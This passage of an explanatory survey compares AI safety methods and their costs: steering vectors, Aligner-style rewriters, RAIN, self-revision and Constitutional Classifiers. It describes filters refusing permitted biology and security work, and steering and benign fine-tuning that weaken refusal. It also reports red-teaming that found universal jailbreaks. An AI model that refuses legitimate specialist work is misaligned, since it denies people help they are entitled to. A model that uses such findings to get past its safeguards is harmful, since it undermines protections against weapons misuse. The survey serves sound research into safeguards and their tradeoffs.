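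If the overlap causes the harm, removing it should repair the vector. For a refusal direction r of length 1, the repaired vector is

v − (v · r) · r

For example, if r is (0.6, 0.8) and v is (1, −2), then v · r is −1 and the repaired vector is (1.6, −1.2), which has no component along r. The next table shows how far steering moved the attack success rate, up or down, in four Qwen2.5 models, averaged over all vectors and strengths. The last column shows how much the repair reduced the effect, averaged over the three conditions.

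| Qwen2.5 model | As written | First attack | Second attack | Reduction after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 3.7 points | 1.4 points | 3.3 points | 11% |
| 7 billion | 2.9 points | 13.5 points | 8.2 points | 20% |
| 14 billion | 3.3 points | 20.6 points | 15.6 points | 20% |
| 32 billion | 2.2 points | 12.7 points | 17.9 points | 19% |

Overlap with the refusal direction predicts very well which vectors do harm, but removing that overlap eliminated only 25% of the harm on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 15% on Gemma-7B. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers restore the part they removed. In either case, the single direction seems to be more a sign of the problem than its main cause.

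The results only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more sensitive to steering. With attacks, the effect grows between 3 and 14 billion weights, but at 32 billion it falls for one attack and rises for the other. On requests as written, it does not grow. The same nominal strength may also push some models harder than others. In a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) halved the strength for the 14-billion-weight model because its activations are larger at the steered layer.

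The overlap affects harmless requests as well. On the Qwen models, a vector for opposing gay rights pointed along the refusal direction. It made attacks less successful but sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. The self-awareness vector had the opposite effect on both. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have concluded that the first vector improved safety.

A developer would not want to use most of these vectors in the harmful direction. Steering towards flattery generally raised the attack success rate, but a developer would normally steer away from flattery, and reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. The 57-point rise therefore shows how bad the interference can get, but it is a poor estimate of a useful vector's effect. Ordinary ability tests might not have revealed the danger, since scores on a general knowledge test moved by less than four points for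 four of the six models.

### Repairing the vectors

Better repairs need harmful examples. Xiong and colleagues built a second compliance vector from 50 harmless requests with helpful answers and 50 harmful ones with refusals. On Llama-3, this vector cut the attack success rate from 36% with the original vector to 5%, compared with 4% for the unsteered model. Under the automated attack, the rate fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% without steering. The model refused 1% of harmless requests with the new vector, which kept half of the original vector's very small reduction in such refusals.

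Li and Kasneci searched for the direction whose removal best restored refusal while keeping the intended effect and not adding refusals of harmless requests. They didn't assume that this would be the refusal direction. The table shows average attack success rates over three behaviours and a range of attacks, including some not used in the search.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
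|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Developers can therefore largely separate a vector's harm to safety from its purpose, at least for these behaviours, but this takes extra work because they must repeat the search for each vector. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar repair that needs 32 harmless and 32 harmful prompts and a few minutes of computing, so the extra work can be small for a developer who knows that the problem exists.

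Their paper also covers the opposite case, steering a model towards refusal to make it safer. On Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the attack success rate on 320 harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests that the model answered in full also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. After the repair, the model answered 61.3% of those harmless requests in full, but the attack success rate rose to 27.5%. The repaired vector was better than no steering on both measures, but it kept only about a quarter of the original gain in safety.

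### Side effects beyond refusal

Steering can disturb more than refusal. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) applied five steering methods to three instruct models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They steered for fewer hallucinations, less social bias or the removal of refusal, and measured the effects on behaviours they weren't targeting, such as flattery, moral judgement and reasoning. Of the 990 effects, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero.

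By that count, 52% of the side effects were harmful. But when Siu and colleagues squared each change before adding them up, harmful changes made up 84.3% of the total. Squaring gives large changes more weight, so a 10-point loss counts as much as a hundred 1-point gains. Comparing the two percentages suggests that the harmful side effects were typically almost twice as large as the beneficial ones.

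Neither figure describes steering for harmless purposes, because both include removing refusal, which is a jailbreak. Removing refusal also did the most damage, accounting for about 72% of the squared total in the breakdown that Siu and colleagues publish. Without it, the harmful share is about 79%, so the imbalance remains, but the side effects are much smaller. Removing refusal typically worsened social behaviours such as flattery by 12.9 points, compared with 3.4 points for steering against hallucination and 3.0 for steering against bias.

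Siu and colleagues found that steering against hallucination or bias changed the attack success rate by less than one point on average, which looks very different from Xiong and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that shifted the model's predictions on harmless requests by more than a fixed KL divergence. When they dropped this limit, side effects often more than doubled. They also tested harmful requests only as written, without attacks, and Li and colleagues found much larger effects with attacks.

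Conditional steering, applied only when a request seems to need it, is meant to spare ordinary answers. It also reduced side effects compared with steering every request, but not reliably. On Llama-3.1-8B, using it against one kind of hallucination left the model partly jailbroken and much more biased.

### Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal too

In steering's defense, training has the same problem. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca's ordinary instructions weakened refusal in all 21 runs on seven chat models. The models fulfilled a larger share of harmful requests, with a median increase of 22 percentage points. Full fine-tuning did more damage. Compliance steering raised the attack success rate by 16, 22 and 37 percentage points in Xiong and colleagues' three models, so steering and LoRA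 fine-tuning look about equally harmful when the aim is general helpfulness.

Fine-tuning may be safer than steering for narrower aims. Training on specific tasks mostly kept the rate within a few points of the original, while JSON steering raised it by 12 to 18 points. But training on school mathematics weakened refusal by 23 to 35 points in one model, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from the same kind of training in two others. These comparisons are rough because the models, harmful requests and judges all differ. The closest training equivalent of compliance steering is teaching a model to answer harmless requests that it used to refuse. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when this change carries over to harmful requests.

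Steering and harmless fine-tuning also seem to weaken refusal through related mechanisms. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the signal for refusal still builds up through the layers after harmless fine-tuning, but the signal for compliance appears earlier and grows stronger. Both methods seem able to make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests without removing what it learned about them.

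A clear advantage of steering is that the developer can remove the vector and get the original refusals back at once. The same flexibility makes testing harder. Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the steered model before release and again after any change to the vector, the layers or the strength. If a service lets customers switch on any combination of ten vectors, it has 1,024 configurations, and a safety test of the unsteered model covers only one of them.

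### Older and smaller models

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, the largest with 32 billion weights. Xiong and colleagues also tried compliance steering on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, and on a version of Llama-3 with extra protection against jailbreaks. They used only 50 harmful requests. Without steering, none of these succeeded as written against either model. With steering, three succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B and one against the hardened Llama-3.

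Steering had a larger effect with the automated attack, raising its success rate from 62% to 84% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 52% to 70% on the hardened model. Stronger safety training may therefore protect a steered model against plain requests without protecting it against a persistent attacker. The sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably, and none of these studies steered a leading commercial model.

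## Rewriting the answer with a second model

In rewriting, a second model takes the user's question and the first model's draft and writes the answer the user sees. Unlike steering, this works even on a commercial model whose weights are secret. A rewriter can also keep the useful parts of a bad answer, whereas a filter that blocks the answer leaves the user with a refusal.

### How Aligner learns to correct

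Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained rewriters with 2, 7 and 13 billion weights. They collected about 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama-2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, leaving good ones unchanged. Each training example has a question x, a draft y₀ and a corrected answer y₁, and the rewriter learns to minimise

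−log μ(y₁ | y₀, x), averaged over the examples

where μ is the probability the rewriter gives to the correction. This is ordinary training on example answers, with the draft added to the input.

The objective comes from a bound on the two models together. Their probability of producing y₁ is a sum over every draft the first model might write, and that sum is at least as large as the term for the one draft in the training data. So

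−log π′(y₁ | x) ≤ −log μ(y₁ | y₀, x) − log π₀(y₀ | x)

where π₀ is the drafting model and π′ is the pair. The last term depends only on the frozen model, so the developer can ignore it and never needs that model's weights or probabilities. The bound is loose, because any particular draft of a few hundred tokens is extremely unlikely. It explains the choice of objective but guarantees little about the result.

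Ji and colleagues argue that correcting an answer is easier than writing one because the draft contains most of the content, so a small model can copy what is good and learn only the changes. To encourage copying, they first trained the rewriter to reproduce some drafts unchanged, which improved the final results. Their argument is convincing for tone and safety but weaker for facts and calculations. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, notes that checking a solution often takes nearly as much knowledge as finding one.

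### Aligner's results

The team attached the same rewriters to 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, without retraining the rewriters for each model. GPT-4 and human annotators compared the rewritten answers with the drafts. The next table shows net win rates (wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons) for the 7-billion-weight Aligner. HarmfulQA, like BeaverTails, consists largely of harmful or risky questions.

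| Drafting model | BeaverTails: helpful | BeaverTails: harmless | HarmfulQA: helpful | HarmfulQA: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.6% | 25.8% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| Claude 2 | 58.4% | 30.3% | 69.4% | 42.1% |
| Alpaca-7B | 34.9% | 47.0% | 38.2% | 70.7% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 5.2% | 2.4% | −6.6% | 4.1% |
| Average of all 11 | 27.6% | 21.2% | 16.1% | 26.4% |

The paper's abstract gives an average gain in helpfulness of 68.9%, but that figure comes from two other tests, one of empathy and one of summarising dialogues. The average on the two sets in the table is 21.9%. If there were no ties, this would mean the rewritten answer was more helpful 61% of the time and less helpful 39%.

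Longer answers may explain some of the gains. Claude 2's answers more than tripled in average length after rewriting, and GPT-4's grew by 61%. But Llama-2-70B-Chat's answers became about a quarter shorter, so Aligner doesn't simply add text.

In one of the paper's own examples, the Aligner seems to make a good draft worse. A user had built a shelf from odd parts, and Llama-2-70B-Chat offered to help with any concerns about its stability. The 13-billion-parameter Aligner replaced this offer with an assurance that the shelf would be sturdy, though nothing in the conversation supported that, and added a long, rambling sentence at the end.

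In *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues at IBM (2025) later tested Aligner on drafts from base models. They used 313 forbidden requests and scored the answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (as harmful as possible).

| Model family | Base model's draft | Draft rewritten by Aligner | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.305 | 0.055 | 0.020 |
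| Mistral-7B | 0.390 | 0.026 | 0.665 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 0.446 | 0.079 | 0.025 |

Rewriting removed most of the harm, though two of the three instruct models did even better. When the team disguised the requests in four ways, the scores after rewriting stayed between 0.02 and 0.14. The team used fixed disguises and did not design an attack specifically to get past the rewriter.

### Computing time and waiting time

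A rewriter has to read the question and the draft, then write a whole answer, even if it changes nothing. Suppose the question has 50 tokens, and the draft and the final answer have 300 each. A 70-billion-weight model processes 350 tokens to produce the draft, and a 7-billion-weight rewriter processes 650. Arithmetic is usually estimated as proportional to weights times tokens, so the rewriter adds about 19%. If the drafting model also has 7 billion weights, the rewriter almost triples the arithmetic.

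Waiting time can grow much more than computation, because the user sees nothing until the draft is complete. The table assumes that the large model writes 50 tokens a second and the rewriter 100, and it ignores the time both models take to read their input. In the last row, the rewriter corrects each 30-token sentence as soon as the large model has written it.

| Method | First visible token | Complete answer |
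|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 0.02 s | 6 s |
| Rewriting the whole draft | 6.01 s | 9 s |
| Rewriting each sentence | 0.61 s | 9 s |

Rewriting the whole draft increases the total response time by 50% and makes the wait for the first word 300 times as long. That wait grows with the length of the draft, so this design is a poor fit for chat services that show text as it is generated. A comparison of eight other techniques left out rewriting because it was too slow.

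Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Aligner adds overhead at inference, but consider it tolerable. They say Aligner takes about as long to run as a Llama 2 chat model of the same size, but don't give a figure in seconds. Azmat and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version took about 20 seconds to process 16 answers at once on one A100 graphics processor, and used up to about 38 gigabytes of memory.

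Ji and colleagues also suggest saving time by pairing a rewriter with a smaller drafting model. Llama-2-13B-Chat and the 13B Aligner, with 26 billion weights in total, came close to Llama-2-70B-Chat on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. But those tests measure helpfulness and harmlessness on risky questions, so they don't show whether the smaller pair has the larger model's knowledge.

According to the paper, aligning a 70-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning takes 22.5 times the resources of training the 7-billion-parameter Aligner, and the developer can reuse the rewriter on other models. Someone still has to write tens of thousands of corrections to train it.

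### Correcting one sentence at a time

Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, built the sentence-by-sentence version:

1. The drafting model writes the next sentence.
2. A small model copies or corrects it, given the question and the answer so far.
3. The program adds the result to the answer, and the drafting model continues from there.

Aligner took ten times as long as Stream Aligner to show its first token, about the ratio in the worked example. Stream Aligner also took 20% less time per token than Aligner. Neither comparison measures how much slower Stream Aligner is than the drafting model alone.

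The design's second advantage is that a correction can change what the drafting model writes next. If the small model fixes an error in the third line of a calculation, the large model can continue from the corrected line. An 8-billion-weight Stream Aligner raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on competition mathematics by 3.5 percentage points. But Lou and colleagues had trained it on the same kind of problem and used only the three easiest of the benchmark's five levels. The result shows that a rewriter can learn to help with mathematics, but it does not show that a rewriter trained for safety would preserve the large model's accuracy in mathematics.

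On risky questions, the results varied greatly with the number of correction rounds. With Llama-2-70B-Chat, the net win rate for helpfulness peaked at 76.1% after three rounds and fell to 9.9% after ten, a drop that Lou and colleagues attribute to excessive length. The net win rate for harmlessness was −32.7% after two rounds and 36.0% after seven. The gains reported in the abstract, 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, are the results for seven rounds. Lou and colleagues compare these with 21.3% and 7.2% for Aligner, the same figures that Ji and colleagues reported for the 2-billion-weight Aligner on HarmfulQA. Stream Aligner's test questions came from a different dataset, so the results may not be directly comparable.

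Correcting each sentence as it is drafted also means finalizing it before the rest of the answer is written. If the second sentence turns out to be misleading once the seventh is written, the user has already read it. The method needs a drafting model that will continue a partly written answer, which rules out services that return only complete replies.

Reading time, which the worked example ignored, matters in long conversations because a separate rewriter must process the whole history. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*, avoid this rereading by building their correctors with a form of LoRA whose added weights are active only during correction. The correctors can then reuse the drafting model's stored results for the earlier text, though the user still has to wait for the draft. In a test with five-turn conversations,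 the delay before correction stayed constant as the conversation grew, whereas it increased with ordinary LoRA.

This design also adds a router, which checks the draft for six kinds of harm and returns it unchanged if it finds none. But the correctors need access to the drafting model's weights, so the method works with fewer models than Aligner. The abstract states that the system preserves task performance, but the experiments cover only routing, harm removal and speed.

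A check before rewriting can also miss harm. Azmat and colleagues tested a 2-billion-parameter rewriter that corrects only the answers it classifies as harmful. On requests that told the model not to refuse, the rewriter lowered the Granite base model's harm score only from 0.575 to 0.496, while Aligner, which has no separate check, lowered it to 0.086.

### RAIN: evaluating, rewinding and trying again

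A model can also correct itself while it writes. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN* (a different team from the one that studied steering vectors), use one frozen model both to write and to judge, with no training. The model proposes several short continuations of the answer, and the program explores them one at a time. After each step, it asks the model whether the text so far is harmful, records −1 for harmful or +1 for harmless, and rewinds. The next continuation to explore is the one with the highest value of

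v + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

Here v is the continuation's average score, p is its probability and n is the number of times the search has visited it. N is the total number of visits to all the candidates, and the experiments used c = 2. Suppose the most likely continuation has a probability of 0.7, and its one visit scored −1. Its total is −1 + 2 × 0.7 × 1/2 = −0.3. An unvisited alternative with a probability of 0.2 gets 0 + 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so the search tries that next. When the search ends, the program keeps the most-visited continuation and moves on to the next part of the answer.

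RAIN raised the share of harmless answers from 82% to 97% on LLaMA 30B, a base model, with no loss of helpfulness. Drawing 500 complete answers and having the model pick one reached 88%. With RAIN, generation took 4.36 times as long on LLaMA 30B and 3.78 times as long on LLaMA-2 70B. Li and colleagues propose fine-tuning a model on RAIN's outputs, which would move the extra computation back into training.

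RAIN depends on the model's judgement. LLaMA-2 7B classified answers correctly only 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while LLaMA-2 70B reached 98%. Small models also became slightly less helpful with RAIN. The tests covered harmlessness, truthfulness and the tone of film reviews, but not mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

### Turning a right answer into a wrong one

In the simplest form of rewriting, a model criticises and revises its own finished answer. Ji and colleagues compared this with Aligner on GPT-4's answers. Self-critique had a higher net win rate than Aligner for helpfulness (26.6% against 17.5%) but a lower one for harmlessness (15.3% against 26.9%).

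Studies of self-revision provide something that the Aligner paper doesn't, a count of correct answers that revision made wrong. If a share a of the drafts is correct, and revision fixes a share f of the wrong ones and breaks a share b of the correct ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · f − a · b

The same reviser can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems were revised, 381 were fixed and 44 were broken, a gain of 25.5 percentage points. Revision fixed about 35% of the wrong answers, but it broke 19.1% of the roughly 230 that had been right. At those rates, revision breaks even when 65% of the draft answers are right. If both rates stayed the same for a model that was right 80% of the time, revision would lower its accuracy by about 8 points.

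The rates probably change, and they may get worse. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, perhaps because a strong model's remaining errors are harder to fix. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, always revising answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings. Llama-3.1-70B fixed 122 wrong answers but made 159 correct ones wrong.

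*MatSciBench* shows a similar pattern across five models that don't reason at length before answering. Self-correction improved 233 answers and worsened 342. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a fault that wasn't there.

Some of these changes have little to do with reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes in an answer's content from changes in whether a grading program can read it, and finds that format explains most of the apparent gains and losses in models of up to 12 billion parameters. Format could also explain Llama-3.1-8B's result, since its starting accuracy of 17% is very low for grade-school mathematics.

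Revision is more reliable when the model can easily check the result. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports the most consistent gains on such tasks, and limited gains for some stronger models. Another protection is to revise several answers and take a vote. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) points out that the other answers can then outvote an isolated mistake, but revising several answers takes several times as much computing.

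A separate rewriter could do better than self-revision because it is trained to copy good drafts. It could also do worse, since it may know much less than the drafting model. Ji and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Aligner improved the 11 models' scores by averages of 2.9% on coding, 1.9% on general knowledge and 5.8% on mathematics. For GPT-4, the gains were 1.9%, 0.7% and 0.1%. The coding test has 164 problems, so GPT-4's gain is about three problems at most. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's result got slightly worse with all three sizes of Aligner.

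These results are some evidence against serious damage, but they are net figures. A gain of 0.1% could mean that Aligner copied almost every answer, or that it fixed many and broke nearly as many.

Azmat and colleagues offer some evidence of how often Aligner leaves a good draft alone. They gave it existing answers from XSTest, the over-refusal test, and counted a rewrite as a substantial change if its similarity to the original fell below a threshold. Only 46–54% of the answers it changed substantially were harmful. The accuracy figures imply that it also substantially changed between 16% and 22% of the harmless answers. The test measured similarity, not quality, so some of those rewrites may have been as good as the originals.

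Nobody in these studies counted how many factually correct drafts a trained rewriter made wrong. None of the four teams that tested trained rewriters used one with a leading model from 2025 or 2026. Drafts from such a model would contain fewer errors for a small rewriter to fix and more correct answers that it could make wrong.

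## Filtering requests and answers

A filter stops a bad exchange instead of correcting it. A classifier, usually a smaller language model, reads the request, the answer or both, and scores how likely the content is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program returns a refusal or sends the request to a weaker model. Everything else passes unchanged, so unlike a rewriter, a filter can't introduce errors into a correct answer. Its drawbacks are the added computation and delay, and the harmless requests it blocks.

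The best-documented case is Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses with its Claude models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The researchers add translations and paraphrases of these, imitations of known jailbreaks, and harmless examples, then train one classifier for requests and one for answers.

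After each token the model writes, the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the program stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold. Users can therefore watch the text appear, which isn't possible when a whole draft has to be rewritten. However, the program can't take back words that the user has already seen, and it may stop a harmless answer because of one high score. Since a single high score is enough to stop an answer, training gradually switches from using the score at each token to using the highest score so far.

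A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges and blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. One limit allowed refusals in a public collection of long chatbot conversations to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

### Three versions

Anthropic tested each version by red-teaming, in which people try to break the protection, often for a reward. The testers mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to every question in a forbidden set.

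| Version | Extra computation | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Red-teaming result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | high (no figure given) | about 44% of traffic refused | no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| 2025 version | 23.7% | up by 0.38 percentage points | one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours |
| 2026 version | about 1% | 0.05% of traffic refused | no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours |

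The prototype's classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected, and were far too strict for a real service. The 2025 version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and a longer list of permitted content. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The universal jailbreak came from a week-long public demonstration described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Participants could see from an automatic grader when they had succeeded, which made their task easier than a real attacker's.

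The 0.38-point rise in refusals is uncertain because it amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic says it was not statistically significant. The filter also covered only chemical weapons. With a constitution covering the prototype's wider range of weapons, the same method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest of the three versions and reports its refusal rate over a month of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents that rate, 0.05%, as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a smaller improvement. In the next table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail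 an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computation | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| 2026 version | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

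Measured this way, refusals fell by about a third from the older design to the final system, though two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The saving in computation is much larger and better supported. If the older design adds 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model, and the final system needs only 3.5% of that addition, it adds 0.8%, close to Anthropic's estimate of about 1%.

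The gain in resistance to attack is less certain because it rests on very few events. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. Participants in a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert testers outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

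### Why the 2026 version costs so little

Reading the request and answer together improved protection but raised the filter's computation by half. Cunningham and colleagues reduced that computation by checking all traffic with a classifier that needs little computation, and using a more demanding one only on what the first flagged. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra computation but doesn't block the user.

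In their two-stage system, the first classifier needed about a third as much computation as the second, and it passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

The first stage accounts for 77% of this, so the next step was to make it cheaper. The 2026 version replaces it with a linear probe, which takes the activations h that the protected model has already computed and calculates

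score = w · h + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. For a model with 46 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide, this takes 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average cost falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier figure. Newer classifier models and better engineering also helped. Replacing the original combined classifier with an updated one had already cut its computation to a third.

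A single unusual word could set off a probe that scores every token separately, so Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens. Harmful and harmless answers can also start with the same words, and ordinary training would teach the probe to give such an opening a 50% chance of harm. The team instead gives most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and raise its score only when the content becomes harmful.

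When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines its score with the second classifier's in nearly equal parts. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. But the design can be used in fewer settings than an ordinary filter. Only someone running the protected model can read its activations, and a probe trained on one model's activations must be retrained for another.

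### What a low error rate means in practice

Harmful requests on these topics are rare, so even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest blocks 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000 harmless requests. If it also catches 95 of the harmful ones, only 95 of the 1,095 blocked requests, or about 9%, are harmful. Halving the false-positive rate raises that share to 16%.

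Most users still lose only one request in a thousand, but false alarms aren't spread evenly. Suppose 5,000 of the million requests come from researchers who study dangerous pathogens, and the filter wrongly blocks 10% of theirs and nobody else's. That is 500 requests, or 0.05% of all traffic, the same as the published rate for the 2026 version. The low overall rate would hide how often the filter blocks those researchers.

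Anthropic's results show some of this unevenness. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even when all were set to refuse 0.1% of general conversations.

### General guard models

Developers without their own classifiers can use a general guard model such as Meta's Llama Guard, which labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe based on a list of hazards that includes violent crime, hate and self-harm. Llama Guard covers more topics than Anthropic's filter and can be used with any model, but unlike a probe, it can't reuse the protected model's computation.

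Take a guard with 8 billion weights, a request of 50 tokens and an answer of 300. Checking the request first and then the whole exchange means reading 400 tokens, which adds about 13% to the arithmetic of a 70-billion-weight model. With a main model of 8 billion weights, it more than doubles the arithmetic. A guard that judges only complete answers also delays the first word about as much as rewriting a whole draft does. (The ALIGNBEAM study measured slowdowns of roughly four to six times with Llama Guard, but it generated three answers per request.)

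In a related comparison, Sharma and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the filter, with plain instructions, with step-by-step reasoning or with 32 examples. All three versions stopped fewer jailbreaks than the trained classifiers, increased refusals more and took more computation. The test favoured the trained classifiers, which used a smaller model and had learned from data about the same topic. It suggests that a specialised filter needs less computation at run time than a general model given the same job, but it doesn't measure Llama Guard's over-refusal.

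### The cost to biologists and security teams

The clearest example of a filter making a model less useful to specialists is Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic released it in June 2026, classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

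That average hid an almost complete block on biology queries when the model launched. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but chose it because Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon and harmful requests can closely resemble ordinary research. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users had harmless requests flagged and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

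In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. The change mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

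Some of this over-refusal resulted from releasing earlier. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, the broad filter imposed a large performance tax on biologists and reduced the time-to-deployment tax for everyone else.

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 update let users search for software vulnerabilities and cut the cybersecurity filter's interventions per coding session by about 60%. The filter still redirected penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, and scans for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

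Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their scores measures the performance tax unusually directly. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a scientific version of the test, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. This smaller gap is too small to mean much, since the standard error on that test was around four points for the previous models. The gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 shows that a filter can noticeably lower a general coding score even when a weaker model takes over the blocked tasks, and refusing those tasks outright would usually lower it more.

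Specialists can regain access by applying to Anthropic's verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. This shifts part of the burden from lost answers to applications and vetting. Anthropic at first limited access to Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, and it requires Mythos customers to let it keep their data for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. Researchers who are outside the programmes or can't accept those terms still face the full performance tax.

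A filter can be narrower if users don't know about it, but then they can't tell why an answer is worse. Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's other safeguards. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards must be more robust because people can probe them. Hidden ones, it said, can be targeted more narrowly and cause very few false positives. It called the decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and made the fallbacks visible.

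### How close this comes to a negligible tax

For an ordinary user, the 2026 classifiers come closer to a negligible tax than any other method considered so far. They add about 1% to computation, let the user see the answer as the model generates it, and refuse one request in 2,000.

The filter also brings a large benefit on the subject it covers. On a sample of prompts from the prototype's red-teaming, ordinary safety training lowered the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%. Adding a request classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an answer classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to safety training because the attackers had often reworded harmful questions to look innocent.

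The objection is that the tax is small because the filter's task is narrow. A weapons filter doesn't reduce the model's flattery, false statements or bad advice. It also can't make a base model follow instructions, so the tax from training an instruct model remains. The 2025 method's higher refusal rate with the wider weapons constitution suggests that covering more topics increases the tax. Twenty filters that each refused a different 0.05% of requests would together refuse 1%.

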